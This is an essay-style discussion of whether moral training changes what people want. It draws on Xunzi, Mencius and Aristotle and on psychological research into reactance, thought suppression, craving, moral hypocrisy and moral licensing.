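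The second kind of mourner is a harder case. For two years everything he eats and wears reminds him that his father is dead. He may begin to notice the absence, remember what his father did for him, and feel a grief he would not have felt if he had gone back to work the next day. Or he may be bored and hungry and count the months. The first outcome would be a real change in what the son feels and the second would be compliance, but the neighbours could not easily tell which had happened, since they would see the same hut and gruel either way. Xunzi is confident that the ritual can lengthen a short grief, but he gives no examples.

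### Does ritual change desires or only govern them?

Scholars disagree about whether Xunzi thought that training changes what people want. In chapter 22 he says that people desire nothing more than life, yet some choose to die. They still want to live, but they cannot approve of living in their circumstances. Tai concludes in *Xunzi on Human Nature and Human Mind* that a person's approval can stop him from acting on any desire, however strong, and can make him act when his desire is weak. *Xúnzǐ on Desire* argues that, for Xunzi, desires are constants of human nature that arise however virtuous we become, so moral improvement changes only how we act on them. The same chapter gives this reading good support, since Xunzi says there that even a humble gatekeeper cannot get rid of his desires. If this reading is right, Xunzi's best people seem to be self-controlled in Aristotle's sense, and his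 work gives little support to the claim that training reshapes desires.

But chapter 1 describes a gentleman who comes to love what he has studied as the eyes love colours and the mouth loves flavours, so that power and profit can no longer sway him. David Nivison stresses another passage from that chapter, in which a gentleman's learning enters his ears, clings to his mind, spreads through his limbs and shows in his actions. Nivison takes this as a total transformation and finds it puzzling that a bad nature could undergo one.

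Bryan Van Norden connects the two chapters by contrasting Xunzi's remark about choosing death with one by the earlier Confucian Mencius, who says that he wants both life and righteousness but would give up his life because he wants righteousness more. On Van Norden's reading, Mencius thinks that people do what they most desire, while Xunzi thinks that they can do what they approve of instead. A beginner can therefore practise ritual because he approves of it, before he has any taste for it, and through the practice he comes to delight in it and desire it.

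Other interpreters disagree about how far the change goes. As Sung reports, T. C. Kline and Antonio Cua think that ritual reconfigures a person's desires, which fits the statement in chapter 19 that ritual nurtures them. David Wong and Kim-chong Chong think that it changes the whole character. Sung defends a version of this stronger view. She argues that desires never move anyone to act by themselves, and that the trouble lies in the heart, which for Xunzi both thinks and feels. She cites passages where he says that a petty person's heart tilts wherever there is profit, while a courageous scholar's does not tilt even if someone offers him a whole state. Ritual corrects the tilt, so a person could keep every appetite he was born with and still stop putting his own advantage first.

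A later paper, *Ethical Transformation in the Xunzi* (Sung 2015), criticises two explanations of how this happens. Fung Yu-lan and Lee Yearley think that people follow the Way, Xunzi's term for the right standards of conduct, because they calculate that it will satisfy more of their desires in the long run. Sung objects that such people haven't changed enough, because they still want only what they wanted before and have just become better at getting it. Cua, Kline and Philip Ivanhoe add that the Way starts as a means and becomes an end, much as money does for Mill's miser, but Sung replies that they haven't shown how this change happens.

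Sung imagines a tourist looking for a French restaurant in a town where Café D is the only one. He has good reason to go there, but if a second French restaurant opened, he would have no reason to prefer Café D. In the same way, someone who keeps to ritual only because it is the one way to get what he wants doesn't yet love ritual, even if he knows there will never be another way. She suggests that people can become aware of others by reflecting on their own feelings. For example, a son who thinks about why his father's death hurts him may realise that his neighbours' losses hurt them too. This is plausible, although a person can also understand how his neighbour feels and use it against him.

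Part of the dispute about desires arises because the word has more than one meaning. Xunzi's term, *yu*, covers mainly what the senses and the body are drawn to, such as food, warmth, rest and survival. Training leaves these desires in place. Aristotle says something similar about the brave man, who minds dying more than others do because his life is worth more. But on the common view, to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. On that view, a man who steadily approves of keeping faith with his friends, and acts on that approval even when it means his death, wants to keep faith with them. So training could give people new desires in the ordinary sense even if their *yu* never change. The passage in chapter 22 leaves open whether the man takes in this the pleasure that Xunzi promises in chapter 1.

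### The first sages

If every good person needed a teacher, Xunzi has to explain how the first teachers became good, since he insists that the sages who created ritual had the same bad nature as everyone else. He raises the question himself in chapter 23 and answers that sages produced ritual as a potter makes a pot from clay. But he doesn't explain why people with that nature would have cared about anything beyond their own advantage.

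Li examines three answers and rejects them all:

- Fung thinks that intelligence was enough, because clever people could see that they would not survive without an orderly society. Li objects that this explains why people needed ritual, but not why self-interested sages would work for the common good instead of using their intelligence for themselves.
- A. C. Graham thinks that people have good desires from birth as well as bad ones, all in disorder, and that the intelligent learn to arrange them. Li replies that a nature containing a love of the right would not be bad in Xunzi's sense.
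- Chong thinks that our desires are neutral and only their consequences are bad. Li agrees about the individual desires, but says that Xunzi also attributes to us a tendency to act on them without restraint, and that this tendency is what makes our nature bad.

Wong bases his answer on chapter 19, where Xunzi says that every creature with awareness loves its own kind. A large bird that has lost its mate circles its old home and cries out before it can bring itself to leave, and human beings feel even more for their parents. Such feelings aren't yet moral, since a man can weep for his father and still cheat his neighbour. But they gave the first sages something besides greed to work with. Nivison turns to chapter 9, where Xunzi says that human beings, unlike animals, have a sense of duty. Nivison takes this to be an empty capacity, which lets people feel bound by rules but doesn't determine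 which rules they adopt.

Ritual may also have existed before anyone loved it. Suppose some early chiefs divided up the land and settled who would speak first at meetings, purely to stop people from fighting. Their children grew up taking turns and giving way, and a few came to like it. Those few were better placed than their parents to improve the rules, and their own children were better placed still. This story fits Xunzi's remark that the sages built up their practices by long effort, and his comparison of rituals to the markers people set up to show where a river is dangerous. However, he usually describes the sages as founders. The story also assumes that practice can make people love a useful rule, so it can't be used to prove that.

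The puzzle is a bigger problem for Xunzi's consistency than for the claim that training can change what people want, because a child today has teachers. But Wong and Nivison both solve it by finding something in human nature that ritual can build on, and Mencius had already argued that moral training is impossible without such a basis.

### Mencius and the willow cups

The philosopher Gaozi told Mencius that making people moral is like carving cups and bowls from a willow tree. Mencius asked whether the carver could follow the willow's nature or had to mutilate the tree. If he had to mutilate it, Mencius argued, then we must also mutilate people to make them moral, and anyone who believes this will come to think of morality as a disaster.

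This objection gives a reason not to teach Gaozi's view, but a discouraging view may still be true. Gaozi could also reply that carving kills the willow, while learning to share does a child no harm. A better argument behind the comparison is that if a child has no inclination to follow a rule, only force can make him follow it, and he will still want what he wanted before. Nietzsche would agree. Mencius thinks only bad moral teaching works this way, while someone who believes that rules merely disguise desires thinks all of it does.

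Mencius holds that morality grows from feelings that people already have. *Mencius and Xunzi* (Voo 2005) describes four of these feelings, which Mencius calls sprouts. Compassion can grow into benevolence, shame into a sense of what is right, respect into the observance of ritual, and the tendency to approve and disapprove into wisdom. As evidence that people have compassion, Mencius says that anyone who suddenly saw a small child about to fall into a well would be alarmed, and not because they wanted the parents' gratitude or a good reputation, or disliked the sound of the child's cries. Mencius thus considered and rejected the explanation that Mandeville gave some two thousand years later for why we save a baby from the fire.

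Mencius compares people's early moral inclinations to sprouts, which need care and can die if rushed. He tells of a farmer who thought his corn was growing too slowly and pulled on each plant to help it grow. By the time his son ran out to look, the plants had withered.

Xunzi replies that having the capacity to do something is different from being able to do it. Nothing about our feet rules out walking across the world, but nobody has managed it. In the same way, an ordinary person could become a sage but probably never will. Voo thinks this criticism doesn't apply to Mencius, who claimed only that our natural feelings are favourable to virtue, not that they are enough for it.

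People can acquire some desires without starting from a matching feeling. A girl may learn chess because her uncle wants an opponent, and three years later lie awake thinking about a rook ending. She needed some curiosity, and perhaps a liking for winning, but no prior interest in chess. The boy might come to love good manners in the same way, as a difficult performance that he does well, and treat his sister with perfect courtesy without caring how she is.

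He can't want her to be happy for her own sake unless her feelings can move him, and it is hard to see how practice could create that capacity from nothing. His parents can make him look at her face when she cries, but something in him has to respond. Xunzi's mourning ritual has the same limit, because it can prolong a son's grief only if he already feels some. So Mencius seems to be right about concern for other people, even if he is wrong about some other things moral teachers want children to love, such as order and good form.

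Training that builds on a feeling a person already has can still give them a new desire, so it does more than bring out what was already there. One of Mencius's own stories shows this. King Xuan of Qi saw an ox on its way to be sacrificed, couldn't bear its frightened look, and told his men to use a sheep instead. Mencius told him that the same feeling would make him a true king if he extended it to his people, who were going hungry. The king pitied one animal that he happened to see, but he had no lasting desire for his people's welfare. If he had acquired one under Mencius's guidance, he would have wanted something new.

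Aristotle's position falls between these two. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle* describes good character as what emerges when we clear away the obstacles to it, which is close to Mencius's image of weeding a field, but Aristotle's examples of builders and lyre players are closer to Xunzi. Wong (2015), in *Early Confucian Philosophy and the Development of Compassion*, argues that the metaphors of cultivation in the early Confucian texts each capture a different aspect of human nature. A single child may well need both methods. The boy's affection for his sister may only need time and encouragement, while his habit of grabbing whatever she is holding will probably need Xunzi's frame.

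### Only a love of approval?

One might still suspect that trained children have learned to love only the praise. The boy's parents smile when he is kind to his sister, and he wanted them to smile before they taught him anything. His training would then have given him only a new way to get something he already wanted. He may be aware of this desire, unlike the disguised desires that Nietzsche describes.

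Aristotle discussed learners' concern for what others think of them under the heading of shame. He denies that shame is a virtue, because a good person would never willingly do anything to be ashamed of. Fussi, in *Aristotle on Shame*, describes a common view that shame is basically selfish, since we feel it when our bad actions threaten our reputation. But Jimenez (2020), in *Aristotle on shame and learning to be good*, argues that shame provides the continuity between what learners do and the virtue they will eventually have, and that it is already a kind of early virtue.

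Her view is more plausible if we separate wanting praise from wanting to deserve it. Curzer describes the Aristotelian sense of shame as a disposition to be pained by the disapproval of good people, so the learner already distinguishes between audiences. Aristotle also says, early in the *Ethics*, that people who seek honour want it from sensible people who know them, and want it for their virtue, as if to reassure themselves that they are good. A boy who only wants praise will be delighted when his grandmother praises him for giving his sister a present that their mother bought, whereas one who wants to deserve it will be uncomfortable.

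A boy who squirms has already acquired a standard he didn't have as an infant. He still may not care much about his sister, and may be kind to her only to be a good brother. Aristotle sees this as a stage that matters because it keeps the boy doing kind things long enough to find out what they are like. Approval can also get in the way, because if his parents applaud every time he helps her, he has a reason to pay attention to them instead of her.

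Sooner or later he will meet people who approve of something else. Suppose he makes friends with older boys he admires, who think it is funny to tease his sister. If he has only ever wanted approval, he should join in and enjoy it, because their approval now matters more to him than his parents'. If he refuses, or joins in and feels wretched when she cries, he wants something for her that no longer depends on approval. Aristotle would say that the boy who joins in and feels wretched doesn't yet have a firm character, but he would not say that the boy's upbringing had left his desires unchanged.

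## Does forbidding something make people want it more?

Aristotle and Xunzi thought that a child could gradually come to love what a rule requires. Many people suspect that forbidding something makes us want it more at first.

The idea that forbidding something makes people want it more is at least as old as the apostle Paul. In the English text of Biblia's *Romans 7:7–14*, he writes that he would not have known what it is to covet if the law had not said "You shall not covet", but that sin seized its opportunity through the commandment and "produced in me all kinds of covetousness". Paul doesn't blame the law, which he calls holy. TIPs' *Translation commentary on Romans 7:8* stresses that, for Paul, the law's purpose was not to help sin, which merely took advantage of it.

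More than three centuries later, Augustine described stealing pears from a tree near his family's vineyard. In *The Stolen Fruit*, an extract from his *Confessions*, he says he already had plenty of better pears and wanted to enjoy the theft itself. He and his friends threw most of the fruit to the pigs. In *Confessions Book II Chapter VI*, he asks whether he could have enjoyed something unlawful only because it was unlawful, and suggests he was after "a sort of counterfeit liberty". He also admits he would not have done it alone, so part of the pleasure may have come from the company.

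### Creating, strengthening or noticing a desire

A prohibition might create a desire, strengthen one that already exists, or only make it more noticeable. Paul's remarks fit all three. He says that the commandment gave sin the chance to produce covetousness in him, that sin was dead without the law but came alive with the commandment, and that he would not have known what coveting was without the law.

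Suppose the boy's parents tell him never to put salt in his sister's milk. If he had never thought of doing this, they may have given him both the idea and the desire. If he already wanted to do it, he may now want to do it more. Or he may want it just as much as before, but think of it at every breakfast because he has to remember not to do it. To show that he wants it more, and doesn't just think of it more often, his parents would have to find that he would now go to more trouble, or give up more, to do it than a similar boy without the rule.

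Augustine didn't care about the pears he stole, so the rule against theft seems to have created his desire to take them. But he may have wanted to feel free long before he noticed the tree. In that case, the rule only gave an old desire a new object, and he would have left the pears alone if he had been allowed to take them.

### When a rule threatens a freedom

In 1966 the American psychologist Jack Brehm turned something like Augustine's explanation into a theory, which he called reactance. When a person believes he is free to do something and someone threatens that freedom, he feels a need to restore it. He may get angry, argue against the restriction or do the forbidden thing to prove that he still can. The forbidden option also becomes more attractive to him, because choosing it would now restore his freedom as well as give him whatever it offered before.

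*Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) describes an early experiment by Brehm and three colleagues in which people could choose a record as a gift. They rated a record as much more desirable after learning that they could not have it. People may react to laws similarly. *Counterfinality* reports that after Dade County in Florida banned detergents containing phosphates in 1972, residents smuggled them in from neighbouring counties or bought them in vast quantities. People in Miami, where the ban applied, also rated these detergents as more effective than people in Tampa did, where it didn't. This may have been reactance, but the ban also gave people in Miami reason to try other detergents, and they may have found that those cleaned less well.

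Most later research has studied the wording of messages. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined 33 studies and found that language that threatens people's freedom, compared with milder language, increased reactance (correlation 0.20), anger (0.21) and negative thoughts (0.17). These effects are modest, since a correlation of 0.20 means that wording accounts for about 4 per cent of the differences in how people reacted. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, analysed 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, reports that reactance made these messages only slightly less persuasive and that results varied widely between experiments.

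Neither analysis shows that people wanted the forbidden thing more. A smoker who reads that he must quit may be angry with whoever wrote the leaflet but want a cigarette just as much as before.

Prohibition can also make people want something less. Laurin and colleagues asked 258 Americans how important it was to them to be able to use a phone while driving. People who had read that their government would definitely ban it rated it as less important than people who had read nothing about a ban. People who had read that officials might still vote the ban down rated it as more important, even when the chance of that was small. Reading about a ban in India had neither effect. An earlier experiment with 76 students found a similar pattern in attitudes to lower speed limits, chiefly among those who drove often.

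Laurin and colleagues suggest that people accept a restriction that is certain, complete and permanent, and resist one that isn't. Being refused a record as a gift, for example, is an incomplete restriction, because the person can still buy it in a shop. But the people who were sure a ban was coming may have been like Aesop's fox, who calls the grapes sour because he can't reach them. To find out whether they wanted to use their phones less or were only consoling themselves, the researchers would have had to lift the ban and see who used them.

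Reactance also seems to fade. *Understanding and reducing opposition to system-level policies* draws on survey data from 49,674 people and six experiments with 4,629 more. People reacted more negatively to policies such as car bans and vaccination mandates before they took effect than afterwards, partly because they thought more beforehand about what they would lose.

If the same is true at home, the worst rule for the boy would be one his parents enforce only on some days, because he would always have a reason to test it. A rule they always enforced might annoy him at first and then stop interesting him.

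### Trying not to think of a white bear

Dostoevsky remarked that if you try not to think of a polar bear, it will come to mind constantly. In 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and three colleagues tested this. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) describes the standard version of the experiment. Two groups spend several minutes thinking, and signal whenever they think of a white bear. For one period, the first group has to suppress the thought. Then both groups may think about anything, and the researchers compare how often each group thinks of the bear.

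Wegner later proposed that suppressing a thought takes two mental processes: an effortful search for distractions and a nearly effortless watch for the unwanted thought. A dieter who wants to stop thinking about cake may try to plan her holiday instead, while still watching for thoughts of cake so that she can deal with them. This works while she has energy to spare, but when she is tired or busy, the search for distractions falters while the watching continues, so she notices every thought of cake. The theory therefore predicts that the thought will be more frequent during suppression if the person has something else to do, and that it will rebound once she stops trying to suppress it.

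*Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) tested both predictions by combining 31 studies. Each study compared people who suppressed a thought with people who concentrated on it, and measured either how often the thought occurred or how readily it came to mind.

| | Suppressors compared with concentrators |
|---|---|
| During suppression, with no other task | 1.38 standard deviations lower |
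| During suppression, with a demanding task or distraction | 0.34 standard deviations higher |
| Afterwards | 0.19 standard deviations higher |

The first result is hardly surprising, because the other group was trying to think of the bear. But Niczyporuk reports that suppressors also usually think of it less than people who are free to think about anything. Wegner predicted the second result. When both groups had to memorise a string of digits, for example, suppressors had the thought in mind more than people who were trying to think it. Some of this difference may arise because memorising digits also makes it harder to concentrate on a bear.

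The rebound is much less certain. It was no longer statistically significant after Wang and colleagues corrected for small studies' tendency to report large effects, although they doubt the correction is conclusive. An earlier meta-analysis, *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, had found a small to moderate rebound. Niczyporuk calculates that the effect was the opposite of the one predicted in 18 per cent of the cases in that analysis and 46 per cent of those in Wang's. Purdon (2020) observes in *Thought Suppression* that people accept the rebound as psychological fact even though the results are highly inconsistent and depend heavily on how researchers run the experiment.

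Another kind of experiment suggests the opposite. People learn pairs of words, then see the first word of some pairs while trying not to think of the second. They later remember these second words less well than words from pairs they didn't see again, so suppression seems to have weakened the memory. In *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, people practised this on their own fears. The fears that had upset them most lost more of their vividness, and the researchers found no rebound three months later.

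Participants in the white bear experiments had no desire for a white bear, so these studies show at most that suppression can make a thought more noticeable. Suppression might also affect a desire, or at least what a person believes about it. Niczyporuk describes the theory that people who keep having a thought they are trying to avoid conclude that they must want to have it. The boy may try not to think about hitting his sister, think about it anyway, and decide that he must want to hit her. Anyone who took his confession as proof of a hidden desire would make the same mistake.

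### Forbidden food

Food is a better test than white bears of whether prohibition strengthens desire, because people want food. *Forbidden fruit* (2001) reports two studies in which researchers forbade some people to eat a food, encouraged others to "choose" to avoid it, and left others free to eat it. Both groups that avoided the food thought about it more, as Wegner would expect, but only those forbidden to eat it wanted it more, as Brehm would expect. This group did not overeat the food afterward.

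A rule can make people want something more, depending on who made the rule. But even the people who wanted the food more didn't want it enough to gorge themselves, and a desire that grows in an afternoon may shrink again within days.

Longer studies measure what happens when people go without a food, whether or not anyone has forbidden it, so they bear more directly on the premise that a blocked drive stays just as strong. *The Psychology of Food Cravings* reports that people tend to crave a particular food, such as chocolate, more when they give it up for a short time, but that their cravings tend to fall when they eat less overall to lose weight. Kahathuduwa and colleagues found this decrease in a 2017 meta-analysis of eight studies, and a separate systematic review found it too. So did most of the studies published over the next three years, which lasted from four weeks to two years.

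*Changes in Food Cravings and Eating Behavior after a Dietary Carbohydrate Restriction* reports that most cravings fell after four weeks on a low-carbohydrate diet. If cravings signalled that the body lacked something, they should have risen. The researchers think the result fits a theory of conditioning better. Under this theory, someone who always eats biscuits in front of the television comes to crave them when she turns it on, and the craving weakens once she stops eating them there.

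These results don't prove that time alone makes the difference. The weight-loss diets lasted longer than the chocolate experiments, but they also restricted food in general rather than one kind, and the dieters usually wanted to lose weight. *Forbidden fruit* suggests that wanting to avoid a food matters. A child whose parents ban sweets for two years has not chosen to give them up, and might not lose his craving as a willing dieter does.

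*Impact of Experimentally Induced Cognitive Dietary Restraint on Eating Behavior Traits* comes close to separating the effects of deliberate restraint from those of eating less. All the women in the experiment were overweight or obese and ate less than they needed, but only some were deliberately restraining themselves. The others ate meals designed to hide the reduction. Deliberate restraint had no effect on appetite, eating habits or signs of stress beyond that of eating less. The researchers warn that the food was very filling, so the women who knew they were dieting may not have felt very deprived.

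Dieters report more cravings than other people, but *Effects of Chocolate Deprivation on Implicit and Explicit Evaluation of Chocolate* points out that surveys taken at a single time can't show that dieting caused the cravings. People who crave chocolate have more reason to diet in the first place.

### Craving after giving up a drug

The desire for a drug may not fade steadily when someone goes without it. *Effects of Length of Abstinence on Decision-Making and Craving in Methamphetamine Abusers* compared groups of users who had stopped for periods between six days and a year. The researchers asked how much they craved the drug, then showed them things associated with it. Craving before these reminders was lower in the groups that had abstained longer. But the craving provoked by the reminders was stronger at three months than at six or fourteen days, then weaker again at six months and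 a year. Each group contained different people, so those still abstaining after a year may have had weaker cravings all along.

Experiments on rats avoid that problem, because the experimenter decides how long each animal goes without. In *Opioid and Sucrose Craving Are Accompanied by Unique Behavioral and Affective Profiles*, rats learned to press a lever for heroin or sugar. When they returned to the lever and its cues, they pressed more after thirty days without the reward than after one. Researchers call this the incubation of craving. It happened with sugar as well as heroin, so it isn't limited to drugs. Reactance can't explain this, because the rats had no rule to resent and going without was enough to increase their craving.

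*Translational opportunities in animal and human models to study alcohol use disorder* describes a similar change in people. In patients who had recently stopped drinking, reminders of alcohol provoked a growing response in the striatum, a part of the brain involved in reward. Patients who took the drug naltrexone did not show this increase and were less likely to relapse in the first three months.

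People also differ in how strongly reminders affect them. In *Cue-Reactors*, smokers who had gone without both food and cigarettes saw reminders of each. Those who had stronger cravings in response to the food reminders also tended to have stronger cravings in response to the cigarette reminders, with a correlation of 0.57. Before they saw the reminders, their cravings for food and cigarettes were not significantly related.

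A desire can therefore arise less often and still become easier to provoke. If the boy spends three months at boarding school, he may hardly think about hitting his sister, and may truthfully tell his parents that he doesn't want to. Then, on his first evening home, she might take his chair and make him angrier than he ever was in the spring. His parents would be wrong to conclude from his term away that the desire had gone, or from one bad evening that it would never go.

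### How long does the pressure last?

These studies support the premise that a denied desire exerts constant pressure, but only for some desires and over some periods. A few days without chocolate can make people want it more, and a drug user may be most vulnerable to reminders several months after stopping. But cravings also weaken in people who go without for longer, with no sign that those people are satisfying them in a disguised form.

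Some evidence now supports both of Nietzsche's remarks on fasting, that a drive can grow stronger when denied and that it can weaken. The evidence gives less support to Freud's idea of an inescapable pressure from inside the body, because the craving that grows during abstinence depends on outside reminders, and a former drinker can avoid many of these by walking home a different way.

### From cravings to moral desires

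The boy's wish to hurt his sister differs from a craving for food or drugs. Going without food or drugs has physical effects that going without a fight does not, and his wish depends more on provocation. In that respect it resembles a craving set off by reminders. But a former smoker can throw away his ashtrays, while the boy will go on seeing his sister every day, so he has many more chances to get angry and to learn that his anger leads to nothing.

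Reactance may also be weaker when people see the point of a moral rule. People feel reactance only when they think they are losing a freedom they were entitled to. Most people feel entitled to choose a record, but a boy who is told not to hit may never have thought he had a right to. *Turning Restriction Into Change* compared voluntary and mandatory versions of an initiative to protect the environment. The mandatory versions provoked more reactance, but the difference was not significant and the sample was small. How parents enforce a rule probably matters too, as experiments with mild and severe threats to children suggest.

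Of the white bear research, the studies on stereotypes come closest to morality. Niczyporuk lists studies in which stereotyped thoughts became more frequent after participants had tried to suppress them. A person who tries not to think in stereotypes usually has a moral reason, or at least knows that others would disapprove. But these studies have the same weaknesses as the other white bear studies, and having a stereotyped thought is not the same as wanting to treat someone badly.

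None of this is good evidence that imposed rules disguise what people want, because people who resent a rule usually know what they want and who is stopping them. The Dade County smugglers, for example, knew they wanted detergent. When reactance does strengthen a desire, it is evidence that imposed rules can change what people want, though not in the way a parent would hope.

Paul's example does point to a kind of rule that is especially likely to backfire, one that forbids a wish and not just an act. A boy who is forbidden even to want to hit his sister has to keep checking whether he wants to, and if Wegner is right, he will find the thought most often when he is tired, busy or upset. His parents could spare him this by telling him that he may have the wish but may not hit her, a rule he can keep whatever he is thinking.

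## Do people under a moral rule hide their motives from others and themselves?

The experiments that come closest to detecting a disguised desire compare what people do with and without an excuse. Researchers pick something that many people want to do but would be ashamed to be seen doing, and give only some participants an innocent explanation for doing it. If those participants do it more often, some of them probably wanted to do it for a shameful reason.

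A person who uses such an excuse may be deceiving others or himself. If the boy knocks over his sister's tower of bricks on purpose and says he tripped, he is deceiving his parents. His desire is disguised in the sense that matters here only if he believes he tripped, and so has deceived himself too.

### A choice of film

In *Avoidance of the Handicapped* (1979), Snyder, Kleck, Strenta and Mentzer asked students to watch and judge a film on one of two television sets. Somebody was already sitting at each set, and one of these two people appeared to be disabled. In the first experiment, 58 per cent of the students sat beside the disabled person when both sets showed the same film, but only 17 per cent did when the films were different. The researchers varied which film was on which set, so a general preference for one film could not explain the difference.

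When both sets showed the same film, a student who sat away from the disabled person had no obvious reason except to avoid that person. With two different films, he could attribute his choice to his taste in films. The samples were small, but the result is good evidence that some students wanted to avoid the disabled person and didn't want this to show.

We can't tell whether the students knew their own motives. One may have thought, "I can always say I prefer slapstick," while another sincerely felt drawn to the film on the other set, and both would have taken the same seat. Other people could see where they sat, so embarrassment is enough to explain their choice, and the experiment shows at most that people deceive others.

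We also can't tell why the students wanted to avoid the disabled person. According to *Evolved Disease-Avoidance Processes* (2003), disability elicits pity, compassion and a desire to help, but also disgust and anxiety. A student afraid of saying something tactless would have sat in the same place as one who felt disgust.

### A coin flip in private

For *In a Very Different Voice* (1997), the psychologist C. Daniel Batson and his colleagues asked students to decide in private which of two tasks to take themselves and which to give to a second participant, who did not in fact exist. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull. In the first study, the researchers did not mention morality, and 16 of 20 women took the raffle task, though only one said afterwards that this was moral.

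In the second study, the researchers suggested flipping a coin and provided one. Ten of the 20 women flipped it, and nine of those ten then took the better task. So did nine of the ten who didn't flip. The chance of a fair coin favouring at least nine of ten people is only about 1 per cent. We would expect about five of the ten to lose, but only one gave the better task away, so most of the losers must have taken it despite the result.

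One way to cheat on a coin flip is to decide what heads means after seeing the coin land heads. A student who did this might honestly believe that she had won. To rule this out, Batson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, labelled the coin clearly, but the results still weren't fair. They concluded that people were avoiding comparing their behaviour with their moral standards, rather than misreading the coin. When participants decided in front of a mirror, which made them more aware of themselves, the coin flips did produce a fair result.

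Ross (2011) describes an earlier experiment by Diener and Wallbom in which 71 per cent of undergraduates cheated on an anagram task in a room without a mirror, compared with 7 per cent in a room with one.

In Batson's third study, however, a mirror made people act less morally if they had not been reminded of moral standards before they chose. These people also adjusted their standards to fit what they had done. A child who sees that his behaviour doesn't match his principles may therefore change the principles.

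### Did the coin flippers deceive themselves?

The mirror's effect is the best evidence that the students hid their motives from themselves. A mirror adds no witness, so it should not have stopped a student who knew she was cheating and felt comfortable about it. But a mirror might also make people feel watched, which could explain the effect too.

People who took the better task after flipping the coin also rated their conduct as more moral than people who took it without flipping did. In *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives*, Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002) tested whether the flippers who had won honestly raised the average rating, and found no support for this explanation. Still, the participants gave these ratings to researchers, and may have wanted to look more moral than they felt.

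*Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* reaches the opposite conclusion from three studies in which 256 participants played the dictator game, where one person divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split. In the third study, people were willing to let an apparently fair coin decide the payoffs only if they could fudge the result. Someone who sincerely wanted a fair procedure should have been just as willing to use a coin flip they couldn't fudge. In the first two studies, hypocrisy was associated with valuing conformity, which suggests a wish to look moral to other people.

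Both interpretations could be partly right. A person may know that he is ignoring the coin, and so have no false belief about what he did, but avoid comparing his behavior with his standards.

If Batson is right about self-deception, his students avoided seeing that they had got the raffle tickets unfairly. They did not hide their desire for the tickets, which they knew they had and which no moral rule forbids. Nietzsche's theatregoer does not suspect himself of cruelty at all, and the coin experiments do not show anyone deceived to that extent.

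In *Moral masquerades* (2008), Batson reviews his experiments and says they provide little evidence of moral integrity, meaning a desire to actually be moral. If this is a claim about people in general, it goes too far, because his participants were choosing between minor tasks and never saw the stranger their choice affected. The mirror would also have had no effect if they had not cared about fairness at all. The results fit either a desire to be fair or a desire only to avoid guilt.

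Some related findings have not held up in larger studies. One well-known experiment suggested that people cheat less after a moral reminder, such as trying to recall the Ten Commandments. In the *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, 25 laboratories repeated it with 5,786 participants. In the main analysis, people who could cheat claimed to have solved slightly more puzzles after a moral reminder than after a neutral one, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Another experiment found that people forgave a selfish act more readily if a member of their own group had committed it. FORRT, an online record of replications, lists *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, which reports two experiments with 610 and 606 participants, as a failed attempt to repeat that finding. Neither project tested the coin or the mirror, but both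 are reasons not to rely heavily on experiments with 20 people.

### Reasons that change to fit the choice

In the film experiment, the researchers supplied the excuse, but people can also make their own by changing which criteria they say matter. *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of hiring and college admissions in which participants chose between candidates with different strengths. In one study, the job was in construction, a field people associate with men. One candidate had more education and the other more experience, and the researchers varied which of them was the man.

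Participants tended to favour the man whether he had more education or more experience. They gave education more weight in the first case than in the second. Each decision looked reasonable on its own, because an employer can sensibly prefer either qualification. The bias showed only when the researchers compared participants who had seen the same qualifications attached to different sexes.

Norton and colleagues think such reasoning makes people appear unbiased to themselves as well as to others. This is plausible, because a person who has read only one pair of applications can't see that he would have reversed his criteria for the other pair. But the shift in criteria would look the same if he knew he wanted a man and was looking for a respectable argument. We could learn more by asking him to rank the qualifications before he saw which candidate had which. If he then chose a man with the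 lower-ranked qualification, he would have to admit the preference or find another excuse.

The hidden motive may be a kind one. The studies also covered bias in favour of people outside the participants' own group. A rule of impartiality may lead an admissions officer who wants to help a disadvantaged applicant to tell himself that he was impressed by her grades.

### Does a good deed license a bad one?

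A person may also use his past good deeds as cover for behaving badly, which is called moral licensing. Merritt, Effron and Monin (2010), in *Moral Self-Licensing*, ask whether these good deeds work as credits or credentials. With a credit, he thinks the good deed makes up for a later act that he still recognises as bad, whereas a credential changes how the later act looks.

*Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a credential from earlier research on restaurants with dress codes. Staff were more likely to turn away a Black couple who broke the code if they had already turned away a white couple for breaking it. The first refusal made the second look like consistent enforcement. Credentials resemble disguise in a way that credits do not, because a person using a credit can know what he is doing.

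The idea of credentials comes from experiments that Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published in 2001. In the first, some participants could reject blatantly sexist statements about "most women", while others saw milder statements about "some women". All then read about a job negotiating with building contractors and said whether it suited one sex better. Men who had rejected the blatant statements favoured a man for the job more than men who had seen the milder ones, by 0.87 standard deviations. Women showed almost no difference. When several laboratories repeated the experiment together, they found an effect in both sexes, but it was only 0.14 standard deviations.

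In Monin and Miller's second experiment, Princeton students first chose one of five applicants for a consulting job. The best applicant was a white woman, a Black man or a white man, depending on the group. Students whose best applicant was a woman or a Black man then leaned more towards a man or a white person, respectively, for a different job than students whose best applicant was a white man, by 0.44 standard deviations. Xiao and colleagues repeated this online and analysed the answers of 932 Americans. When the outstanding applicant was a Black man, participants' later preference for a white police officer barely changed (0.08 standard deviations). When the outstanding applicant was a woman, participants later leaned less towards a man, by 0.38 standard deviations, which is the opposite of what licensing predicts.

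Ferguson and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of past moral behavior*, put the average licensing effect at 0.11, about a third of the 2015 estimate by Blanken and colleagues. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, repeated a random sample of licensing studies that they could run online, with 2.5 times as many participants. About 73 per cent of the original findings had shown licensing. Of the 25 replication findings, two showed licensing, one of them only marginally, and 18 showed no clear effect. The other five showed moral consistency, in which people who have behaved well go on behaving well.

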